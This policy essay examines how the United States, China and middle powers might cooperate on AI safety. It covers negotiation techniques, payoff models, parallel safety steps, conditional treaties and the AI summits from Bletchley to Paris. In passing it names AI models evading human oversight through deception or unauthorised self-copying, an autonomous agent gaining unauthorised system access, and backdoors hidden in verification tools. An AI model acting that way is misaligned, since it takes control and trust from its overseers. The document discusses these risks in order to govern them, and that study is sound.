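Bucknall and colleagues examined whether rivals can separate safety from advantage. For four areas of technical work, they rated how far cooperation would carry each of the dangers that rivals fear:

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
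| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They score best because they mostly record what everyone already knows. The danger is political, because states and companies both use standard-setting to promote their own interests.

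Verification means confirming a claim that someone has already made. A verifier might check whether a developer trained a particular model on a particular dataset, without trying to discover anything else about the training data. Because the parties know the claim in advance, they can limit what they reveal. But an inspector who enters a data centre to check its computing power may also see its security systems. A rival that helps build the checking tool could hide a backdoor in it and fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and rewarding people who find flaws.

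Evaluations are riskier because testers try to get a model's best performance, and their methods can also make it more useful. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their reasoning models. A good test for a dangerous capability also lets anyone who wants that capability measure their progress. Tests for false or biased content mostly avoid these problems. The main worry with shared infrastructure is that it has many uses. A partner could run harmful projects on a computing cluster meant for safety research, or tamper with the cluster, although sharing it also makes misuse easier to notice.

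These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Bucknall and colleagues looked at the risks of cooperating and left the benefits to later research, so they don't claim to have found the best areas for cooperation. Leaving out the benefits matters most for protocols, which may be safe partly because a document that records common knowledge requires little of anyone. Researching verification together is also easier than verifying anything today. Bucknall and colleagues call methods for checking the use of computing power "nascent".

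Real proposals don't always fit one row of the table. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" with China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Comparing general procedures would be work on protocols, while exchanging tests for cyber or biological capabilities would be work on evaluations, which carries more of the risk.

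### Whether small agreements grow

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren argue from precedent that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides get something useful. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. Brookings published a similar plan for the two countries to regularly exchange information and research on assessing and reducing the risks of AI models. It would postpone negotiating red lines and restrictions on model releases until the two sides had restored a minimum of trust.

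It makes sense that governments would build trust by keeping promises to each other, because they can learn things about a partner from a kept promise that they can't learn from a speech. The American and Chinese experience so far is less encouraging. In November 2024, the two presidents agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, described this to the Los Angeles Times as "a breaking of the seal". He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they didn't seem very interested. Their attitude changed in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. Fear of a new model seems to have done more to revive the talks than any trust remaining from the 2024 agreement.

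Small agreements may also not lead to larger ones. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September 2026 summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks, so a modest agreement may be worth having even if no larger one follows.

### The techniques

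Roger Fisher and William Ury popularised the best-known technique in *Getting to Yes* (1981). They distinguish a party's position, which is what it demands, from its interest, which is why it demands it. At Camp David in 1978, Egypt demanded the return of all of the Sinai, which Israel had occupied since 1967, and Israel demanded to keep part of it. Egypt's interest was sovereignty, while Israel's was security, above all keeping Egyptian tanks away from its border. The two countries agreed to return the whole peninsula to Egypt and demilitarise large parts of it.

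China's resistance to AI limits may leave room for a similar solution. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that China worries "security" may become a tool for restricting its technological development (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*). If that is the main reason it resists, Beijing might accept safety terms that don't affect its access to technology. Tsinghua CISS, the university's centre for international security, has published a suggestion that the two countries see themselves as "co-risk bearers" instead of technological competitors. But a new label won't remove a real conflict of interests. Trump said in September 2026, "We're leading China in AI, and frankly I want to keep it that way", so asking him why he opposes a common slowdown would only confirm that he wants the lead.

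A second technique is to trade across issues that the parties value differently. Suppose two states are drafting rules for warning each other about AI accidents. State A wants warnings within hours and with full technical detail, while State B wants weeks to investigate first and wants to share little detail. Suppose also that getting its way on speed is worth 6 points to A and getting its way on detail is worth 2, while for B speed is worth 2 and detail is worth 6. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 4 points (half of 6 plus half of 2). If A gets fast warnings and B gets to leave out the detail, each gets 6.

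The biggest possible trade between Washington and Beijing would be safety commitments for access to chips. The Chinese delegation in Geneva quickly turned the conversation to export controls, so Beijing clearly sees a connection. The Brookings plan, however, would keep any talks on export controls separate. Advocates of problem-solving therefore disagree about how much the talks should cover. A wide agenda allows more trades, but it also lets a dispute about chips stop work on accidents.

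Narrowing the talks avoids that dispute by leaving out the contested subject. One Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China would limit the US-China dialogue to high-risk issues such as cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control and nuclear command. She also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. In her view, a narrow agenda protects China's other interests as well as making agreement easier. But it may leave out the subjects that matter most.

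Neutral technical wording helps when a phrase has become loaded. For example, "loss of control" can sound speculative to one side, and "limits" can sound like containment. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, suggested to VOA that one trigger for a warning could be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Officials can use that trigger without agreeing on whether superintelligence is coming.

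Neutral analysis can also change governments' positions. Fisher and Ury describe a dispute in the Law of the Sea talks over how much mining companies should pay in advance for seabed sites. India proposed $60 million per site, and the United States wanted no initial fee. Both sides gradually accepted an economic model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as objective. The model showed that India's fee would make mining almost impossible but that companies could afford some fee, and both governments reconsidered. AI has no model that good, and the closest equivalent is the international scientific report on AI safety, whose 2024 interim edition involved 30 countries, including the United States and China.

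The last technique is to have a mediator write and revise a single draft. At Camp David, American officials wrote a text, asked each side what was wrong with it, and revised it without asking anyone to accept it. After thirteen days and about 23 drafts, they had a version they could recommend. The parties criticise a draft that belongs to neither of them, so nobody has to make a public concession. They can also tell the mediator things they would not tell each other. A summit host can mediate a declaration this way. It is harder to see who could mediate between the United States and China, since the United States rejects a UN role in governing AI and few other governments have the technical knowledge and the trust of both countries.

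### Liu Chong's shared vocabulary

In late September 2026, soon after the Trump–Xi summit, Liu Chong proposed that the United States and China begin with a common language for AI risk. Liu heads a centre for technology and strategy at CICIR, a Chinese think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. The Korean journalist 최 summarises the plan in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, citing the South China Morning Post.

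Liu thinks AI changes too fast for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous systems. He would replace abstract red lines with a system that adjusts the response as the risk changes. Governments, companies and researchers would first need to agree on how much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous autonomy, what model behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow down or stop training. The two countries would not have to share core technology or model parameters, or adopt the same industrial policy. Liu wants this minimum of cooperation to continue even if competition gets worse.

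The proposal uses several of the techniques above. It replaces a dispute about limits with technical definitions, and it includes an open statement of what China would not ask for. It also addresses a weakness of fixed thresholds, which go out of date as methods improve. But someone would have to decide which level of risk the world had reached. If each government decides for itself, a state that wants to keep training can claim that the level for stopping is still some way off. That state would find it harder to deny crossing a fixed threshold, even if that threshold is crude.

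Agreeing on a shared vocabulary is also a bigger step than it sounds. If two governments agree on when developers should stop training, they have agreed on much of a limit, even if they don't call it one. Liu also asks more of the American side. He wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, because many of the most advanced American models are closed to outsiders. An American negotiator could see this as a request for information about the leading country's technology. Liu does not speak for the Chinese government, but his institute's connections make the proposal more interesting than an ordinary academic paper.

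### The negotiator's dilemma

David Lax and James Sebenius explain in *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986) why asking for information makes people suspicious. Negotiators have to create value by finding a deal that is better for everyone, and claim value by getting a good share of it. To create value, they need to be open about what they want. But a party that reveals what it wants most also reveals what it would give up the most to get. Lax and Sebenius call this the negotiator's dilemma.

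In the accident-warning example, if A and B both say honestly which issue matters more to them, they make the trade and each gets 6. If both hide their priorities, they meet halfway on both issues and each gets 4. If only A is honest, it has admitted that it cares little about detail, so it can't convincingly hold out for more. B gets its way on detail and claims that fast warnings would hurt it as much as detailed ones, so A settles for halfway on speed. B then gets 6 + 1 = 7 and A gets 3.

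| | B is open | B is guarded |
|---|---|---|
| **A is open** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **A is guarded** | 7, 3 | 4, 4 |

The first number in each pair is A's payoff. Each state does better by being guarded, whatever the other does, so both end up with 4 when they could have had 6. This loss occurs while they are still deciding what to agree on, before there is any agreement to break.

Both governments have this fear. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally" see an American proposal to limit any capability as "a trap". The newspaper describes the corresponding American fear that Beijing will say it is behind to win a handicap and larger concessions. It cites as precedents China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity agreement with the Obama administration, both of which Washington now believes put American companies at a disadvantage.

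Daniel Remler led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden and took part in the Geneva talks. He doubts Chinese claims of having no interest in artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a human can) and of not understanding its risks. He does not think China has fallen behind by choice. Heads of leading Chinese laboratories have complained about their shortage of computing power, and some have said they may never catch up. He wants Washington to approach the talks with "clear-eyed expectations anchored to our own national interests".

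The WTO precedent supports the warning better than the cyber one does. China did join the WTO claiming to be a developing country, although it also had to accept some stricter terms than other members. The main cyber agreement, in 2015, was a mutual promise not to steal commercial secrets, and American officials later accused China of breaking it. That accusation is a reason to worry about cheating, but it has little to do with pleading weakness. Remler also acknowledges that China's shortage of computing power is real, so a Chinese negotiator who mentions it may be both telling the truth and using it to win a concession.

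Stokes and Remler (2026) favour discussing military AI with China. They argue that successful talks would reduce the risk of war between the two powers, and that if China walked out or grandstanded, Washington would at least look responsible.

### Making openness safer

Schelling suggested limiting the danger by dividing a large exchange into small ones. If two people each promise a large donation on condition that the other gives too, whoever pays first may lose the whole amount. If they take turns paying small amounts, each can test the other while risking little. Governments can do the same with steps they can reverse, since they can cancel a meeting, suspend a warning arrangement or let a trial period expire. But they cannot take back a secret once they have disclosed it, so the first exchanges should involve information that would do little harm if the other side misused it.

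Governments can also insist on reciprocal disclosure, in which each side provides the same kind of information at the same time. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials expect talks to give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing presumably expects to learn something too. But the same kind of information may be more valuable from one side than from the other. If both sides describe how they test their best models, the side with the better models probably reveals more. Reciprocity also depends on who attends, because people without technical knowledge have little to disclose. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* criticizes Beijing for sending non-technical representatives to the dialogue that began under Biden.

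The safest topics are those where cheating gains little. In the example, B gains 1 by hiding its priorities from an honest partner. Suppose A discovers this with probability $d$, and both states are guarded from then on. Each then gets 4 at every later meeting instead of 6. If B expects $N$ more meetings, honesty is the better choice when

$$2dN \geq 1.$$

A 12.5% chance of discovery is enough to keep B honest when four more meetings are to come, but the chance has to be 50% when only one is left. This is a good argument for the regular meetings that Godek and Elmgren recommend.

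A secret breach of a limit on training could be worth far more. If B would gain 20 from it, with all else unchanged, B would risk losing at most 8 over four meetings, so it would cheat even if it were certain to be caught. The R Street Institute also thinks a breach would be very unlikely to be discovered. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 could limit warships by tonnage, but the institute sees no equivalent measure for AI. It argues that nobody could tell a research programme that obeyed a treaty from one that violated it. It therefore wants the United States to talk to China without signing any agreement.

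That advice allows joint research on verification, which Bucknall and colleagues rate as one of the safer areas. If the research fails, neither government will have accepted a limit it can't check. If it succeeds, $d$ rises, and the two governments could consider commitments that would be reckless today, though they would still need a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating.

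## The case for parallel steps and smaller coalitions

A government can act on a danger at home without waiting for a rival's promise that it couldn't verify. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls a strategy based on this idea "AI safety in parallel". Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks binding agreements between Washington and Beijing are probably out of reach for now. He proposes that each country adopt the safeguards its own security requires, whatever the other does, and that the two share what they learn along the way. Other writers also doubt that all states can agree at once, but they would start with a smaller group and use its markets or chips to draw in the rest.

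### Safety in parallel

Sheehan thinks the notes worth comparing are mostly about testing, such as how to find out whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade its operator's control. He would want even an adversary to use a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, so the figures only illustrate that the gain in safety should outweigh the gain in capability. He also expects to learn from China, whose regulators have spent four years building a system of mandatory registration and testing for models. He thinks Americans could borrow parts of that system without its political controls on speech.

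Brookings, which credits Sheehan with the word "parallel", applies the idea more strictly. It argues that neither government should test its models, adopt a safety protocol or slow development only because the other agrees to do the same or offers something in return. This rules out the agreement Chris McGuire wants, which would place modest constraints on both countries' AI.

This approach drops three familiar parts of a negotiation, the first of which is issue linkage. Sheehan would walk away if Chinese officials wanted only to trade safety for chips, because he thinks a country that takes up safety as a half-hearted concession will do it badly. His argument is convincing for testing, since a laboratory that doesn't want to find a problem can easily avoid finding it. It is less convincing for a duty like disclosing the locations of big data centres, which a reluctant government can do as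 well as an eager one.

Parallel steps also require no concessions, which removes much of the reason for states to hide their priorities. States give up little sovereignty, because each writes its own rules and discloses only what it chooses to.

Parallel steps involve no verification, because nobody has promised anything. Sheehan hopes for confidence that the other side understands the risks, rather than trust in its intentions. He argues that a long technical conversation often shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. But a government can understand a risk and still decide to run it, and Sheehan accepts that understanding doesn't guarantee action.

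Brookings offers the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons as a model. By its account, Biden and Xi each already favoured human control, and their officials negotiated only when and where to say so. If that is right, the statement barely changed what either government would do. Parallel action can change more when one side learns of a test it didn't know about, but it will rarely make a government do something it thinks is against its interests.

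### Restraint that depends on the rival

The approach runs into trouble when a safeguard is worth having only if both states adopt it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states are each about to build a dangerous new model and could delay it by a year. Each delay makes both states safer, which each state values at 2. A state that delays alone also loses 5 because its rival pulls ahead, and the rival gains an amount $G$ from doing so. The payoffs to one state are:

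| | Rival delays | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Delay** | 4 | −3 |
| **Continue** | 2 + $G$ | 0 |

Neither state will delay regardless of what the other does, so strictly parallel action leaves both at 0 when they could have had 4. Whether talking helps depends on $G$. If $p$ is the probability that the rival delays, delaying is the better choice when $4p - 3(1-p) \geq (2+G)p$, which for $G$ below 5 means

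$$p \geq \frac{3}{5-G}.$$

When $G$ is 1, a state needs to be 75% sure of its rival. Sheehan's conversations might provide some of that assurance if they show that the other side fears the same model. When $G$ is more than 2, the required probability is above 100%, so no amount of reassurance is enough. The states would then need an agreement they can check and a penalty for breaking it.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the same choice between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far better than people at virtually all economically relevant work). It finds that a moratorium isn't necessarily against a state's self-interest. Whether it is depends partly on the size of the winner's advantage ($G$ in the example), which governments disagree about.

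*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that international restraint will require mutual verification, and suggests that states start by exchanging information about the locations of major data centres and the capabilities of unreleased models. This would help each state judge how close its rival is to something catastrophic. It would also break the Brookings rule, since each government would presumably disclose this information only if the other did.

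Some restraint benefits a state even when its rival offers nothing in return. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that if other countries came to see American AI as a threat to their survival, they might take extreme preventive action against the United States. Washington could reduce that danger by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. But it could restrain its use of AI in this way while still building it as fast as possible, and adversaries would have to find the restraint credible.

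### Bush and Gorbachev in 1991

The best-known precedent for reciprocal steps without a treaty is from the end of the Cold War. On 27 September 1991, a month after the failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, more than 2,000 artillery shells and missile warheads. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He ordered strategic bombers and 450 ageing Minuteman II missiles to stand down from alert.

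Mikhail Gorbachev answered eight days later. He said the Soviet Union would destroy its nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for short-range missiles, and remove tactical weapons from ships and submarines. It would also take 503 long-range missiles off alert and stop nuclear testing for a year. By May 1992 Moscow had moved the tactical warheads in the other former Soviet republics back to Russia, and in July Bush reported that the American withdrawal was complete. By comparison, the START treaty on long-range weapons, which the two leaders signed in July 1991, had taken nine years to negotiate.

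The speed came partly from leaving out verification. Neither side inspected the other's withdrawals or watched it dismantle warheads, and they didn't exchange an agreed count of their starting stockpiles. Outside estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 differ by thousands, so nobody outside Russia can say what share it destroyed. American officials later complained that Russia had not fully kept its word on ground-launched weapons, which Russia disputed. The pledges also were not legally binding, so when Russia announced in 2023 that it was moving tactical warheads into Belarus, other governments had no treaty from 1991 to invoke.

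The episode fits Sheehan's argument quite well in one respect, since each leader had his own reasons to take the steps that went through. Bush feared that Soviet warheads would go astray as the country broke up, and American nuclear artillery in Germany had lost most of its purpose after Germany united and the Warsaw Pact dissolved. The conditional offers were less successful. Gorbachev proposed to eliminate naval tactical weapons, and to put aircraft bombs into central storage, if the United States did the same. The United States accepted neither proposal and kept some of its bombs in Europe. Bush's own proposal to abolish land-based missiles with multiple warheads led to a second START treaty, which never entered into force.

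But Bush said in his speech that he expected "equally bold steps" from Moscow, so his initiative was closer to an opening move than to the strictly independent action that Brookings describes. The comparison is also weak on the point that matters most for AI, because both militaries gave up weapons that had become a burden and kept the long-range forces they relied on. Improving security for model weights might resemble giving up nuclear artillery, because a government loses little by acting first. Slowing frontier development is more like giving up long-range missiles, most of which the two sides left to treaties with inspections in 1991.

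### The conditional treaty

People who want more than parallel steps have to say who should agree first. Scholefield and colleagues call their plan for audits above a compute threshold a conditional AI safety treaty. The safety institutes would set and revise the threshold. Once a developer crossed it, its duties would begin while the model was still in training:

- The institutes, or other public bodies, would test the model at intervals, with partial or full access to its internal workings. They could require a safety case, a structured argument that the risks stay below set levels.
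- Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management.
- Cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much compute each one used.
- If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to make the developer pause.

The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. Unlike some of the plans it draws on, it has no exemption for an international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues say it must include the United States and China to be effective, so it isn't a plan for a small group, although it depends on institutes and practices that a few allied countries built first. They also recognise that governments may not agree until public perceptions of the risk change, possibly only after AI has caused visible harm. This is one reason they want incident reporting to start early.

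A small group of states could use trade to attract more members. Scholefield and colleagues discuss a plan by Robert Trager and others in which an international body would certify states, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that cooperation among allies grow into an international agency, and that only countries that met its safeguards could import the most advanced chips. He notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each product that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

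MIRI, a research organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be built safely, similarly argues that a coalition doesn't need every country if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore starts with the United States and China as the first members of an executive council, and keeps the number of parties small so that the council can respond quickly. Other countries would join on terms set by those two.

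### What middle powers can do

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer of its own but whose market, regional influence or regulation gives it some say over how companies deploy models and what those companies must demonstrate. Such a jurisdiction can't regulate models as they are created, because that happens elsewhere.

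In September 2026, Norway and Finland tried to organise these states. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 first signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call is not binding and doesn't specify the thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

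PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose backing such requests with market pressure. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before release and independent audits. They would also share testing facilities and an incident-monitoring system, and agree on red lines before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

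How much pressure these states could apply differs between the two leaders. The table is a judgement about that.

| Asset | Leverage over the United States | Leverage over China |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | Considerable, since most users of American platforms live abroad, but Washington can retaliate | Weak for models that anyone can download, stronger for paid services |
| Chips and chip-making machines | Dutch machines and Taiwanese and South Korean factories are very hard to replace, but their owners rely on American technology or protection | Largely spent, because export controls already block the best products |
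| Talent | Slight, as pay and computing power attract researchers to the leading laboratories | Slight |
| Votes | Enough to create a UN body, but not to make Washington take part | Greater, because Beijing wants the UN to be the main channel and seeks developing countries' support |

Market access is probably the best of these assets. A coalition can use it to secure testing and disclosure, but probably not restraint. Suppose a new model would earn its developer 100 a year worldwide, with 30 of that from coalition countries. If the coalition requires tests that delay the release everywhere by a month, complying costs the developer about 8 and refusing costs 30, so it complies. If the coalition demands that the developer never train the model, complying costs 100 and refusing still costs only 30, so it refuses.

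The developer could also comply more cheaply by releasing the model at home on time and delaying it only in the coalition's countries, which would cost about 2.5. Those countries would then get a tested product a month late, while criminals elsewhere could already be using the untested one against them. The coalition therefore has to insist on tests before release anywhere, and American officials would object to that much more strongly. Brookings notes that China's models are almost all open source. A coalition could forbid its banks and hospitals to use an uncertified model, but it could hardly stop people from downloading one.

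In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), Gideon Rachman is sceptical, arguing that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) accepts that no middle power can match either leader alone but argues that together they can preserve some real choice. Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers to invest in what powerful AI will need, such as factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors, instead of trying to build frontier models. These investments would give them something to bargain with later but wouldn't make anyone's models safer now.

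Dependence on the United States makes it hard for a coalition to hold together, because Washington can offer each member a separate deal. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the September call and also belong to Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain group, as do Japan and South Korea, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). A government can consistently belong to both, but one that depends on the American supply chain will think carefully before shutting out an American model.

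A coalition also needs people who can run the tests it demands. Britain has one of the most experienced safety institutes, so its absence from the call matters more than its market size suggests. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had promised British leadership on a global agreement, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls the absence noticeable. In November 2026, the British and Norwegian governments said they intended to share practice on security, testing and evaluation, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. This step is modest, but without something like it, nobody could enforce a market-access rule.

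### Dean Ball on doing things in order

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues for postponing all of this. He accepts that AI may one day need global governance but sees no current path to it, and he doubts that anyone could enforce global limits without monitoring every country's use of AI. Although he doesn't oppose diplomacy, he thinks the United States should focus on domestic rules that other countries could adopt if an opening comes, because such openings may be brief and a country with a working system will be better placed to use them.

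Ball proposes a partly private system, in which a government commission would license several private bodies to set standards and audit developers every year. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would get protection from lawsuits over harm caused by other people's misuse of their models. If the commission found a private body negligent and revoked its licence, every developer that body had certified would lose this protection, which would give developers a reason to avoid lax auditors. Ball expects private bodies to work across borders more easily than governments do.

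His argument for getting domestic practice right first is strong, since a state that can't audit its own companies has little to offer in a treaty about audits. He also makes the useful objection that many compute thresholds failed to capture the first reasoning models, which owed much of their ability to later training. He would regulate the company rather than the model. But the incentive he offers is protection from American-style lawsuits. Allies with similar courts might copy it, while China, which already requires companies to register their models, has no obvious use for it.

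The sequence is also riskier than it looks. Ball thinks China will inevitably build its own advanced chip industry, and that chip controls will then stop working as a foreign policy tool. If he is right, the reward in Belfield's plan loses value every year, and a government that perfects its domestic rules first may have nothing left to offer. By contrast, *The Closing Window* recommends that governments track AI hardware and keep its supply chain concentrated now, so that restraint remains possible later.

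Someone can agree with Ball about what to do first without accepting his remedy. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* quotes Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, who says that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. Ball would instead use protection from liability to attract companies.

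### What would count as evidence

A Chinese laboratory using a test that American officials had described, or the reverse, would be better evidence for Sheehan's view than new safeguards in both countries, which each might have adopted without any dialogue. His case would also be stronger if the talks collapsed over chips and both governments kept tightening their rules, especially if a rule slowed a country's own companies and not its rival's. His case would be weaker if a government dropped a safeguard and cited its rival's progress as the reason. A credible offer from either government to slow down if the other did would also count against him, because countries limited to strictly parallel steps could not accept it.

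A coalition works if a developer changes what it does outside the coalition's borders, for instance by delaying a worldwide release until the auditors have finished. The strategy will have failed if companies delay only in member countries and those members, under pressure from their own businesses or from Washington, start granting exemptions. More signatures would be little evidence of success, since the September call, which more than 30 leaders had endorsed by the end of October 2026, didn't oblige any of them to do anything.

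## The summit declarations and the United Nations

In February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on AI after a summit in New Delhi. A year earlier, the United States had refused to sign a similar declaration in Paris. Neither text was binding, so signing would have required very little of a government. Comparing the two decisions therefore helps to show what states will accept when many of them negotiate at once, and how little of a safety commitment may be left by the time they all agree. Britain started these summits to discuss the dangers of frontier AI, but the declaration from the fourth summit no longer used the word "safety".

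### Bletchley, November 2023

Britain convened the first summit at Bletchley Park to "identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). It limited the meeting to 100 people from 30 countries, as CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* reports. It also secured American support beforehand. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak asked President Biden to back the idea during a visit to Washington in June, which BNN Bloomberg (2023) took as a sign that Britain was the junior partner.

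China was harder to accommodate. Fortune (2023) reports that the British government wanted China to attend the summit but also wanted to limit its involvement. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, spoke favourably of China's attendance but said it "might not be appropriate" for China to join some sessions where "like-minded countries" were working together.

Britain's solution was two texts. On the first day, all 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Their commitments were much milder. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write "respective risk-based policies", and they recognised twice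 that countries might differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They encouraged developers to be open about their safety plans in a "context-appropriate" way. No government promised to test a model, report an incident or hold back a release.

Wording like this requires states to give up almost no sovereignty, which probably made it easier for each side to accept phrases the other wanted. China signed a text about protecting human rights and fundamental freedoms, and rich countries signed one about addressing the development gap. Fortune reports that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a statement calling for stricter measures than those in the declaration their government signed.

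On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU agreed with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to work together on testing new models before and after release (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023). The governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in their countries. They also planned to share the results with countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so safely. Each government would still act under its own laws and work with others that had "aligned interests".

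China isn't on that list. But *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) reports that its vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, attended closed meetings of government leaders on the second day, though nobody acknowledged this publicly at the time. The public list of participants therefore made China look more excluded than it was.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit and kept the same invitation list, inviting China only to the ministers' meeting, as CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* explains. The leaders met online on the first day. The ten countries and the EU that had supported the testing statement at Bletchley signed both a declaration, which included a promise to promote "democratic values", and a statement of intent to build a network for AI safety science. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending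 the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains both documents.

The ministers' statement came closer to a real safety commitment than any other government text from the four summits. Ministers planned to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Their examples of severe risks were a model helping non-state actors acquire chemical or biological weapons and a model evading human oversight through deception or by copying itself without permission.

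The ministers accepted a role in setting up domestic risk frameworks, but they referred only to models that are "commercially or publicly available". This seems to exclude models that a company uses only internally or that an army builds for itself. The text's weapons example also leaves out governments that use a model to build weapons.

China did not join the ministerial statement. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists 27 countries and the EU as signatories, and says China took part in person and engaged in the safety discussions. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) also reports that China attended the meeting but did not join the agreement.

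The British account doesn't explain why China, Brazil and Ireland signed the Bletchley Declaration but are missing from the Seoul list. China may have refused on grounds of sovereignty, since shared thresholds would give foreigners some say in when a Chinese model counts as dangerous, and the Bletchley Declaration contains no thresholds. But its absence is weak evidence of this, because Brazil and Ireland are missing too and neither had a frontier developer to protect. Mexico and New Zealand are on the Seoul list but weren't among the original countries at Bletchley.

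The confusion about China probably comes partly from the company pledges, which one Chinese firm did sign. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Samsung, two from the United Arab Emirates and China's Zhipu.ai. Each agreed to publish a framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its frontier models and which risks it would consider intolerable. If it couldn't keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy" the model at all.

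Taken literally, that is a stronger promise than any government made at these summits. But the companies would set their own thresholds, with advice from their home governments "as appropriate". This arrangement avoided the sovereignty problem because Zhipu could make a promise about its own models without the Chinese government accepting any obligation to foreign governments. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

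### Paris, February 2025

France changed the summits' name and purpose. According to CSIS, President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity, and to attract investment in French AI. He invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries and announced €109 billion in investment commitments. The larger guest list helped attract investment but made consensus harder to reach.

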